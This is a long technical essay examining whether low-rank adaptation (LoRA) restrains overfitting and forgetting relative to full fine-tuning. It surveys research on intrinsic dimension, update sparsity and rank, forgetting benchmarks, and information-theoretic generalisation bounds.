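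Suppose there are 100 examples, five strong directions of variance 1, and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.00001. The noise term is 5/100 + 100/100,000, or 0.051, and the total variance of 6 is small compared with the number of examples. With only 200 weak directions, the noise term rises to 0.55. It would also be 0.55 with 100,000 weak directions if their variances were unequal enough to reduce Rₖ to 200. The same noise can therefore affect two models with the same number of parameters by amounts that differ tenfold.

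### Intrinsic dimension

Researchers have also measured how many free directions a model needs in order to learn a task. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, confined training to a random slice of the weight space:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

P is a fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the d numbers in z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the model reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. It was about 750 for a handwritten-digit classifier with 199,210 weights.

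Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million weights, needed about 200 adjustable numbers to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at judging whether two sentences were paraphrases. Larger models tended to need fewer. The result helped motivate LoRA and underlies compression-based guarantees of generalisation.

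A low intrinsic dimension strongly supports premise 2. A random 200-dimensional slice of such a large space would almost never contain a good solution unless the set of good solutions extended in nearly all the remaining directions. The experiments show that a restricted search can succeed, at least up to the 90% threshold. However, they don't show that an unrestricted search fails, which of the good solutions full fine-tuning reaches, or whether it overfits on the way there.

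### How many weights change

Another way to study premise 3 is to compare a model's weights before and after full fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for publicly released models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

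The researchers then repeated two runs from the start with every weight outside the changed subnetwork frozen. In one, on mathematics problems, the restricted run scored 72.2% and the full run 69.8%, and every final weight agreed to within 0.0001 between the two models. Identifying the subnetwork required completing the full run first, so a developer cannot use this method to choose in advance which weights to train. Even 5% of an eight-billion-parameter model is 400 million weights, still far more than the rewards can determine.

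Later work disputed what "unchanged" means here. Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant bits. Miahi and Belilovsky explain that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears in rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, and at a learning rate of 0.000003 Adam would need about 26 steps in the same direction to cross it. In their runs, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% showed no change after rounding. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes accumulate.

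Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured one GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter model in four number formats.

| Number format | Weights that change in one step |
|---|---|
| float32 (most precise) | 99.46% |
| float16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (least precise) | 0.07% |

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32 and got identical performance with almost no unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues' original count also depended on a tolerance, since they treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Their appendix shows that a tolerance a thousand times stricter lowers the unchanged share from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another, though it hardly affects the GRPO model they tested.

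The contrast with supervised training remained when Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted the changed weights using a test designed for bfloat16. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, but they argue that rounding cannot fully explain it, because the software accumulated updates in float32. They also compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, against the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

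Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates. Weight size could also produce some of the overlap between runs, because small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily and all five runs began with the same small weights. The overlap vanished when the researchers rotated the weight matrices without changing what the model computed, but a rotation also changes which weights are small, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

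Reinforcement learning in full precision therefore changes almost every weight, mostly by tiny amounts. The subnetwork finding is better evidence about the size of these changes than about how many degrees of freedom training uses.

### How many directions an update uses

An update that touches every weight can still be concentrated in a few directions. Any weight change can be split into independent directions, each with a strength σᵢ called a singular value. If pᵢ is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared strengths, then Kazakov and Javat define the effective rank as

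exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This measure equals the number of directions when all are equally strong, and approaches 1 when one dominates. Other papers use different measures, which can give very different values for the same matrix. For example, an update might have 1,000 directions, one of which holds half the total squared strength while the other 999 share the rest equally.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
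| Rank (all non-zero directions) | 1,000 |
| Effective rank computed from σᵢ | 927 |
| Effective rank computed from σᵢ² | 63 |
| Stable rank (1 divided by the largest pᵢ) | 2 |

Published measurements of full fine-tuning conflict in this way. Mukherjee and colleagues report that updates from reinforcement learning reach 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank. Kazakov and Javat, using squared strengths, find that full fine-tuning has a markedly lower effective rank than two structured adapters, even though the adapters have less than 0.6% as many trainable parameters. The adapters are DoRA, which treats the size and direction of the weights separately, and QuanTA, which builds the update from a network of small tensors.

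*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that the same update can look nearly full rank by one measure and low rank by another. In a half-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, 97.3% of the update's directions had at least 1% of the strength of the largest, close to the 99.6% in a random matrix. The stable rank was 9.7% of its maximum, compared with 43.6% for the random matrix. The update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the tail held most of the total squared strength. Thirteen pairs of released models, with up to eight billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

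The training objective also affects how many directions an update uses. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same rank-16 LoRA on eight models with different objectives, keeping the parameter count the same. The LoRA's effective rank fell during GRPO at every learning rate they tried, but began to rise during supervised fine-tuning at moderate rates. By changing one ingredient at a time, they traced the difference to GRPO's subtraction of the group's mean reward.

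An update can be concentrated without reflecting useful learning. Altaf trained one model on answer pairs with their real preference labels and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped at random, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model chose the preferred answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, but the stable ranks of their updates were almost identical, at 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum. Training on text with scrambled word order produced the most concentrated update of all.

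### What the extra directions contain

Altaf's experiments also provide some evidence for premise 3. Two preference-training runs with different random seeds and mostly different examples produced updates with a cosine similarity of 0.084. If each update consists of a shared part and an unrelated remainder, the shared part accounts for about 8% of its squared length. Most of each update was therefore specific to its run. Both models still learned the preferences, choosing the better answer in 65% and 74% of new pairs, so the run-specific part did not prevent generalisation. Some of that part may have been useful learning from different examples. The comparison also covers only one small model.

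Training moves the weights in particular directions, and which directions it uses matters far more than how many. When Altaf gave the base version of Qwen3-0.6B a random update of the same size as its real post-training update, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real update raised it to 64.5%. Giving the random update the same singular values as the real one did not prevent the drop.

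*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* provides the most direct test of premise 3. It trained two models on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO and, every ten steps, discarded all but the strongest direction of each accumulated weight change. The method builds on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), which isolates that direction to measure its contribution to reasoning gains. The restricted runs had clearly lower training rewards than ordinary GRPO but only slightly lower test accuracy. The discarded directions seemed to improve performance on the training puzzles with little benefit elsewhere, as premise 3 predicts.

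Discarding most of an update every ten steps disrupts the model. The rewards recorded while it recovers would be low even if overfitting had not decreased, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment also compared average training rewards with test accuracy, and this comparison does not measure the generalisation gap.

According to the paper, the weaker directions were not pure noise either. Keeping only the strongest direction of one finished model's update, and enlarging it to the size of the full update, lowered the model's instruction-following score from 78.2% to 74.6% and its safety score from 77.4% to 73.2%. But the model had scored 78.7% and 78.3% before reinforcement learning, when it had none of these directions. The scores may therefore have dropped because the strongest direction was enlarged, not because the others were removed.

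Premise 3 may be true of particular training runs, but a raw parameter count does not establish it. The count gives the number of ways a model could change, whereas overfitting depends on which of those changes the optimiser makes and how strongly they affect the model's outputs on new inputs.

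## What restricting an update to low rank does and does not prevent

According to premise 4, a low-rank restriction removes most of the directions in which training could go wrong but still lets it reach a good solution. Testing this requires separating the rank limit from LoRA's other changes. A developer who switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA usually also freezes the original weights, starts B at zero, scales the update by α/r, raises the learning rate and chooses which layers to adapt. Any of these choices could explain a difference in results.

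### What the rank limit excludes

Li and colleagues write LoRA as ordinary fine-tuning with a constraint. If L is the training loss and Δ is the change to a weight matrix W, LoRA solves

minimise L(W + Δ) subject to rank(Δ) ≤ r

Writing Δ as a product of two thin matrices satisfies the constraint automatically, so an ordinary optimiser can do the training. At rank 1, every possible change has the form

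Δ = c · uvᵀ

where u and v are vectors of length 1 and c is a number. For an input x, the layer's output changes by c(v · x)u. This is zero whenever x is perpendicular to v, so in a layer with 4,096 inputs a rank-1 update cannot affect the response to 4,095 independent directions. Full fine-tuning offers no such guarantee.

However, the constraint doesn't limit c. Suppose a model gives a wrong token a probability of 1%, and a rank-1 update adds 2 to the token's log-odds, which raises its probability to 7%. If the effect is proportional to c, making c five times as large keeps the rank at 1 but adds 10 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to 99.6%. The KL divergence from the original prediction is 0.04 in the first case and 5.3 in the second. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion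 using a simplified mathematical model of attention, in which forgetting sets in as the size of the low-rank update increases.

The rank limit excludes nothing in a layer with one output, because the layer's weights form a matrix with a single row, and the rank of such a matrix cannot exceed 1. The three weights in the earlier example form such a matrix, so a rank-1 limit allows every solution, including the distant (−7, −10, 10) and the one that fits a wrong label, (1, 1, 2).

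### The other parts of a LoRA recipe

| Part | What it excludes | A harmful update it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rank limit | Changes that depend on more than r independent input features | One strong direction that favours a wrong answer on many inputs |
| Frozen original weights | Permanent loss of the original model | An adapter that cancels the strongest direction in W |
| B starts at zero | Any change before the first step | The same overfitted solution, reached later |
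| Scale α/r | Nothing, since A and B can grow | A large update made by a large B |
| Learning rate | Large changes within a few steps | Slow drift over many passes |
| Choice of layers | Changes to the weights of other layers | An attention adapter that focuses on a misleading word |

Freezing the original weights lets the developer recover them by removing the adapter, but it doesn't protect the adapted model's behavior. If σuvᵀ is the largest singular component of a weight matrix W, the rank-1 update −σuvᵀ deletes it. The rank limit also applies only to one adapter at a time. *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee et al., 2026) describes a variant called Chain of LoRA, which merges each finished adapter into the weights and trains another. Four rank-16 adapters trained this way can produce a combined update of rank 64.

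Starting B at zero makes LoRA begin at the pretrained model, but full fine-tuning begins there too, so LoRA gains no advantage from its starting point. The zero start does slow LoRA's first steps, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that the effective learning rate rises as B grows. The starting values also influence which solution training finds. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the output directions of the update generally rotated more when B started at zero, and the input directions rotated more when A started at zero.

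The scale α/r is largely interchangeable with other settings. Thinking Machines Lab shows that, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in Adam, halving α and doubling the learning rate for B leaves training unchanged. But most developers use a single learning rate for A and B, so the choice of α can still matter. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared α = 8 with α = 2r. The two were equally accurate on the target tasks, but α = 8 caused much more forgetting, even though it is the smaller value for most ranks and so seems more cautious.

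The learning rate strongly affects forgetting under either method. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify satellite photographs, and then tested it on everyday objects. With full fine-tuning, raising the learning rate cut the share of its original accuracy that CLIP kept from 55.0% to 3.7%. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also found more forgetting at higher rates in language models with about a billion parameters. At the settings that worked best on the satellite photographs, LoRA kept far more of CLIP's original accuracy than full fine-tuning did (86.4% against 41.2%), but its accuracy on the photographs was two points lower (95.2% against 97.2%).

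Restricting the adapter to certain layers can make learning worse without saving parameters. Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers, although both had about 250 million parameters. Attention-only adapters also learned more slowly on small datasets, where the adapter's capacity could not have been the problem.

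### Other restraints on the same objective

Developers can restrain fine-tuning in several other ways, most of which can be combined with LoRA. In the table, ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ, and λ and β set the strength of a penalty.

| Method | Objective | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | minimise L(W + Δ) | Nothing |
| LoRA | minimise L(W + Δ) subject to rank(Δ) ≤ r | Number of directions |
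| Ordinary weight decay | minimise L(W + Δ) + λ‖W + Δ‖² | Size of the weights |
| Decay towards the original | minimise L(W + Δ) + λ‖Δ‖² | Size of the change |
| Dropout | minimise the average of L(W + Δ) over random deletions of internal signals | Reliance on any one signal |
| Early stopping | minimise L(W + Δ) subject to Δ being reachable in T steps | Length of training |
| Divergence penalty | minimise L(W + Δ) + β · KL(original outputs, new outputs) | Change in outputs |

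Only the divergence penalty acts directly on the model's outputs, and only for the prompts on which the developer computes it. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, which can damage a pretrained model. Weight decay on A and B instead pulls the update towards zero, and so pulls the model back towards its original state.

LoRA can cause less forgetting when training also penalizes each change according to its estimated importance to the model's earlier skills. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA substantially reduced performance on those skills, and that adding this penalty recovered about four percentage points. Stronger penalties preserved more of the earlier performance but slowed learning on the new task. The recovery suggests that the rank limit alone had not prevented many of the harmful changes.

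### Less learning and less forgetting

The best-known evidence that LoRA acts as a restraint comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using either question-and-answer pairs or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy on new programming or mathematics problems, and the second is average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. A lower second figure means more forgetting.

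| Training data | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions, 4 passes | 35.8% / 65.2% | 49.8% / 63.1% | 47.0% / 51.2% |
| Mathematics questions, 4 passes | 58.0% / 61.6% | 62.5% / 59.9% | 64.2% / 59.0% |
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | 16.2% / 63.5% | 22.4% / 61.7% | 26.3% / 54.5% |
| Raw mathematics text, 20 billion tokens | 15.8% / 63.7% | 20.2% / 61.6% | 29.3% / 61.8% |

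On programming questions, LoRA at rank 256 performed as well as full fine-tuning and forgot far less, so its advantage didn't come from learning less. In mathematics, the two methods forgot similar amounts, but full fine-tuning learned more. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

These scores measure off-task drift. The closest evidence on the generalisation gap comes from runs with more passes over the mathematics questions. By the sixteenth pass, scores on new problems had fallen from their peaks by 4.3 points with full fine-tuning, 4.0 at rank 256 and 1.1 at rank 16. These declines don't establish the size of any gap, because there are no matching scores on the training questions, but they suggest that rank 256 offered almost no protection against training for too long. Rank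 16 declined less, but full fine-tuning still had the highest score after sixteen passes.

Biderman and colleagues also tried ordinary weight decay and attention dropout, at two strengths each, on the programming questions. Models trained with either method learned and forgot about as much as those given unrestrained full fine-tuning, and weight decay began to harm performance in longer runs. Models trained with LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot much less. The comparison did not include a penalty on the distance from the original weights or on the change in outputs, either of which would be a closer alternative to LoRA.

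A lower learning rate is another alternative. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared many learning rates and intermediate checkpoints. In their GPT-2 experiments, every LoRA checkpoint had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that forgot less and learned at least as much. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off, the opposite of what premise 4 suggests. The result depends on fine-tuning with the same optimiser used to pretrain the model. When they considered only the rate at which each method learned best, they reproduced the pattern that Biderman and colleagues had found.

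Liu, Wang and Zhang also confirmed the result on Llama-2-7B, but only for mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. Liu, Wang and Zhang's evidence on programming comes from the much smaller GPT-2. LoRA's advantage on code at seven billion parameters could therefore still be real, though part of it may come from the choice of learning rate.

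### When the restriction costs accuracy

A rank limit does harm when the change a task needs has more important directions than the limit allows. If the change has 64 equally strong directions, the best rank-16 update can reproduce only a quarter of its squared size. If it has four directions, with strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, a rank-1 update can reproduce 64/85 of its squared size, or about 75%. Because the result depends on how strength is distributed across directions as well as on their number, a low rank can be adequate for one task and seriously inadequate for another with fewer directions in total.

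In the raw-code results, for example, LoRA at rank 256 needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the score that full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion. Biderman and colleagues found that the changes made by full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA, with rank measured as the number of directions needed to explain 90% of the variation. They point out that a low-rank solution may still have existed, even though full fine-tuning didn't produce one.

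A low-rank adapter can also run out of capacity to store information from its training data. When the smaller adapters in Thinking Machines Lab's supervised experiments reached their capacity, further training became less efficient, though the loss didn't stop at a fixed floor. The 320,000 bits in the lab's MATH rewards are well below this limit, so capacity is a greater concern for large collections of written text than for correctness rewards.

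Some of LoRA's disadvantage comes from training a product of two matrices. With 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so developers can largely avoid this problem by keeping batches small.

### New directions in LoRA updates

The rank limit may also cause forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues split each weight matrix into independent directions and compared the strongest ones before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing directions slightly, while LoRA introduced strong new ones, which they called intruder dimensions, whose cosine similarity to every direction in the pretrained matrix was below a chosen threshold. Intruders appeared in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256 but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics. This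 may be because a low-rank adapter has to concentrate its change in a few directions, each of which must then be strong.

To test whether the intruder directions caused forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, reducing these directions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength increased forgetting. The low-rank update therefore contained strong directions that did little for the task and harmed the model on other tasks. Under premise 3, this kind of harm comes from the freedom of full fine-tuning.

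LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in these experiments, even when both reached the same target accuracy. The exceptions were at high learning rates and when the model was trained on six tasks in sequence. In the six-task experiment, the researchers merged each adapter into the weights before training the next, so intruder dimensions accumulated, and the lowest ranks lost the most performance on earlier tasks.

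*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for BERT, an older language model. Average forgetting was 19.9% under full fine-tuning and 0.6% under LoRA. But full fine-tuning had higher final accuracy across tasks (64.5% compared with 59.5%), so LoRA learned less but kept more of what it learned. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), LoRA learned less about clinical guidelines than full fine-tuning and also lost more on five outside benchmarks, with the largest difference in instruction-following.

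Adapters of the same size can also cause different amounts of forgetting, so rank alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets. *Least but not Last* (2026) started adapters in different groups of the pretrained model's own directions. In one comparison, starting from the strongest directions caused about twice as much forgetting as starting from intermediate ones, though their accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six kinds of adapter and found that plain LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine of twelve settings.

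### Output divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the KL divergence with other possible predictors of forgetting. They pretrained a small network on images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For each predictor, they calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that it explained.

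| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original outputs, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

In the language-model experiments, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. To check that the relationship wasn't specific to one algorithm, a network was trained with supervision on the digit task, using the correct labels closest to its original predictions. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

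The study's results favour output divergence over the size of the weight change as a predictor of forgetting. They don't show whether a low-rank limit reduces forgetting, because all the training methods produced full-rank updates that, in full precision, changed almost every weight. The study also provides no R² for the rank of the update or the number of weights changed. A low-rank limit could still reduce forgetting by reducing the divergence.

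*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared 48 settings of LoRA and full fine-tuning, with different learning rates, datasets and training lengths. In most of them, the tuned model's KL divergence from the original was between 0.02 and 0.3 per token. Beyond 0.3, the model's helpfulness score collapsed. Full fine-tuning could stay within this range even at a relatively high learning rate, so developers worried about forgetting would learn more from monitoring the divergence than from counting trainable weights.

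### Sparse updates

Instead of limiting the rank, a developer can limit how many weights change:

minimise L(W + Δ) subject to Δ having at most k non-zero entries

This constraint doesn't bound the size of the change either, since a single weight can become arbitrarily large. Cadenhead and colleagues tested a structured version they call Cheap LoRA. It fixes A to select r of the layer's inputs and trains only B, so only r columns of the weight matrix can change. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, this leaves 65,536 trainable parameters, half as many as LoRA.

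Neither LoRA nor Cheap LoRA was consistently better. With Llama-3-8B on a test of reasoning about family relationships, Cheap LoRA scored 55.5%, compared with 48.7% for LoRA and 50.3% for full fine-tuning. With TinyLlama on logic questions, Cheap LoRA scored 39.1%, compared with 41.5% for LoRA and 47.5% for full fine-tuning.

Cadenhead and colleagues also measured the generalisation gap directly, as the loss on new examples minus the loss on training examples. The figures below are comparable within each row but not between rows, because the tasks use different losses.

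| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Cheap LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, office and household images | 0.485 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| DeBERTa v2 XXL, paraphrases | 0.061 | 0.020 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3-8B, family relationships | 2.53 | 2.66 | 2.69 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, program writing | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.042 |
| GPT-2 Small, restaurant descriptions | 0.165 | 0.193 | 0.177 |

Full fine-tuning had a much larger gap than LoRA in the first two tasks and a slightly smaller one in the other three. A small gap doesn't guarantee a better model. On another image task, full fine-tuning had the smallest gap of all the methods and the lowest test accuracy. On the household images, full fine-tuning's gap was seven times LoRA's, but its accuracy was only half a percentage point lower.

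A sparse update can also restrict training to stored memories. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) gave a Qwen model a bank of memory slots and trained only the slots most relevant to each batch. One version that added memory to the model raised accuracy on medical questions from 34.4% to 36.9% and lowered it on general trivia only from 25.6% to 25.2%. LoRA reached 39.0% on the medical questions but lost about 6 points on trivia, and full fine-tuning reached 39.8% but lost 9.3 points.

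A version that replaced part of the model with memory did worse than LoRA on both tests, reaching only 35.4% on medical questions and losing 7.7 points on trivia, even though its updates were also sparse. Replacing existing components may itself have damaged the model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. It does show that a developer can't use the number of weights a method trains to judge how well it will preserve a model's abilities.

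## What generalisation bounds say about small updates

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that a model is not much less accurate on new examples than on its training examples. If such a guarantee held for adapters but not for full fine-tuning, the case for adapters would no longer depend on the results of particular experiments.

Suppose a developer fixes a model in advance and tests it on 1,000 randomly drawn questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the score exceeds the model's true accuracy by at most √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the developer instead tests 1,024 models and keeps the best, its score may be partly luck, and the limit rises to √((ln 1,024 + ln 20) / 2,000), or 7.0 points. Training makes the same kind of choice among vastly more candidates. A generalisation bound therefore grows with the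 range of models training can choose from and shrinks with the number of examples. A bound of 100 points or more rules out nothing, and researchers call it vacuous.

### Information about the training set

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, measured this choice by the mutual information I(S; W), which is how much the trained weights W reveal about the training set S. For n independent examples, they proved that

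|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² × I(S; W) / n)

Here σ describes how widely the loss varies, and it is at most 1/2 for an error rate. With σ = 1/2 and information measured in bits, the right-hand side is √(0.347 × bits / n). The average gap is zero if the weights do not depend on the data, but it can be as large as 59 points if they store one bit per example. The bound guarantees a gap of at most 10 points only if the weights store no more than 0.029 bits per example, or about 14 bits for 500 film reviews.

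This formula does not include the number of weights. Xu and Raginsky suggest limiting the information directly, for example by adding random noise during training. A developer could do that while changing every weight.

In practice, the mutual information is very hard to calculate. It can even be infinite: *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that the bound becomes vacuous when continuous data completely determine continuous weights. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, avoid this by assuming that the developer rounds each trained number to q bits. An adapter can't reveal more about the data than the total number of bits it contains, so for LoRA at rank r

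|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² ln 2 × r × q × D / n)

where D adds up the input and output dimensions of all the adapted matrices. The table applies this to a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per parameter. The first row extends the same reasoning to full fine-tuning.

| What training may change | Bits | Largest gap allowed with 500 examples | Examples needed to guarantee 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
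| The whole matrix | 268 million | 43,100 points | 9.3 billion |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 2.1 million | 3,810 points | 73 million |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 131,072 | 953 points | 4.5 million |
| LoRA, rank 1, with A frozen | 65,536 | 674 points | 2.3 million |

With 500 examples, neither the bound for rank 1 nor the bound for the whole matrix excludes any possible outcome, even though the rank 1 bound is 45 times smaller, which seems to favour adapters.

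The last row reflects the main proposal of Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, to leave A at its random starting values and train only B. This reduces the bound by a factor of √2. In their image-classification experiments, training one matrix consistently left a smaller difference between training and test accuracy than training both, which agrees with the direction of the prediction. The smaller difference sometimes came from learning less. On TerraIncognita, the hardest dataset to fit with adapters, test accuracy within the training domain was 80% with only B trained, 87% with standard LoRA and 95% with full fine-tuning.

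### Reward bits per problem

The same formula can test the idea that correctness rewards carry too little information to cause overfitting. The rewards in Thinking Machines Lab's MATH run supplied at most 320,000 bits. Neither the lab nor Xu and Raginsky put that figure into the bound, but the calculation is short. The run had 10,000 problems, and the 32 answers to each problem do not count as separate examples, because they share a question. The bound is therefore

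√(0.347 × 320,000 / 10,000) = 3.33

or 333 points, which is vacuous. A guarantee of 10 points would require the final weights to retain no more than 289 bits about the training set, less than 0.1% of what the rewards could supply. A small total is not enough, because the guarantee depends on the number of bits per distinct problem, and 32 is far too many.

The amount of stored information could be lower or higher than 320,000 bits. It could be lower because rewards for the same problem provide overlapping information. If every answer were a whole number from 0 to 999, the rewards could provide at most 10 bits about each answer, however many attempts were made, and the bound would fall to 186 points. The amount could also be higher, because the updates depend on the wording of the questions as well, which a count of reward bits leaves out.

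Tan and colleagues' measurements suggest that a trained model may retain very little about its training problems. If the 57 bits they measured in the adapter after GRPO were all it had stored about the 2,000 problems, the bound would be about 10 points. For the 193 bits left by supervised fine-tuning, it would be about 18. But their method detects only stored answers, so these figures are illustrations rather than guarantees.

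### Bounds that grow with rank

Xu and Raginsky's bound describes the average over many training runs, whereas a developer usually has only one. Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, therefore derived a bound that holds with high probability for a single run. It covers adapters in which one factor is random and frozen. Ignoring logarithms, the largest gap between true and measured loss grows in proportion to

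√(r / N)

for rank r and N training examples. Quadrupling the rank doubles the gap that the bound allows, and quadrupling the data halves it.

The theorem assumes a fully connected network, which is simpler than a transformer. It also assumes that the trained entries stay below a fixed size, that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the output, and that the examples are independent of each other and of the random factor. Under these conditions, the bound covers every model the adapter could represent, however the developer trains it, so it does not account for any tendency of the optimiser to find solutions that generalise well.

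The constants matter as much as the rate. The main term of the bound is 24√(qA/N), where q is the number of trainable parameters, N is the number of training examples, and A depends on the network's depth and the size of its weights. Even if A were 1, this term would fall below 100 percentage points only with more than 576 examples per trainable parameter. A rank-1 adapter with one trained factor on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would need about 2.4 million examples.

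Kratsios and colleagues also give a lower bound, which they describe as matching the upper bound at a rate of 1/√N. The two match in their dependence on the number of examples, but the lower bound does not depend on the rank. In their construction, the network copies an input that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the correct output is always 0. Its loss on each example is effectively a coin toss, and the average of N tosses typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√N), or 2.2 percentage points for 500 examples. The formal theorem is weaker, stating only that the gap exceeds 1/N with high probability. This gap would appear even without training, so it isn't evidence that a higher rank causes overfitting. The proof also requires the random factor to be B, whereas developers normally freeze A.

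In experiments with CLIP, the measured gap generally rose with rank, but more slowly than √r. Kratsios and colleagues had expected the slower growth because their bound describes the worst case over all datasets and training methods.

*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on excess risk that both grow with the rank r. Excess risk is how much worse the trained model is than the best possible one. For d × d matrices and n examples, the upper bound is proportional to r × d × log n / n and the lower bound to r × d / n. With d = 4,096, r × d is 4,096 at rank 1, 65,536 at rank 16 and 16.8 million when r = d, where the update is unrestricted. Up to constants, these are the numbers of examples a method needs in the worst case.

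This result supports premise 4, but the upper bound assumes that the change the task needs has rank r or less. The lower bound's figure of 16.8 million examples applies to the hardest full-rank tasks, so it does not show that full fine-tuning needs that many to learn a rank-1 change. On an easier task, an optimiser that favours simple solutions could need far fewer, even if every weight is free to move.

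### A bound for correctness rewards

All the bounds so far are vacuous for realistic adapters and datasets. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained useful guarantees for a model with four billion parameters by measuring capacity as the description length of the update. This is the number of bits needed to describe the change from the pretrained model to the trained one to someone who already has the pretrained model and a fixed decoding program, so neither adds to the length.

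With probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem guarantees that

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − Δ × (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

The terms have the following meanings.

- Measured accuracy is the share of right answers when the trained model answers each of m training prompts n times.
- Δ is the range of the reward, which is 1 for a right-or-wrong mark.
- C is the description length in bits, and 2 ln C pays for marking where the description ends.
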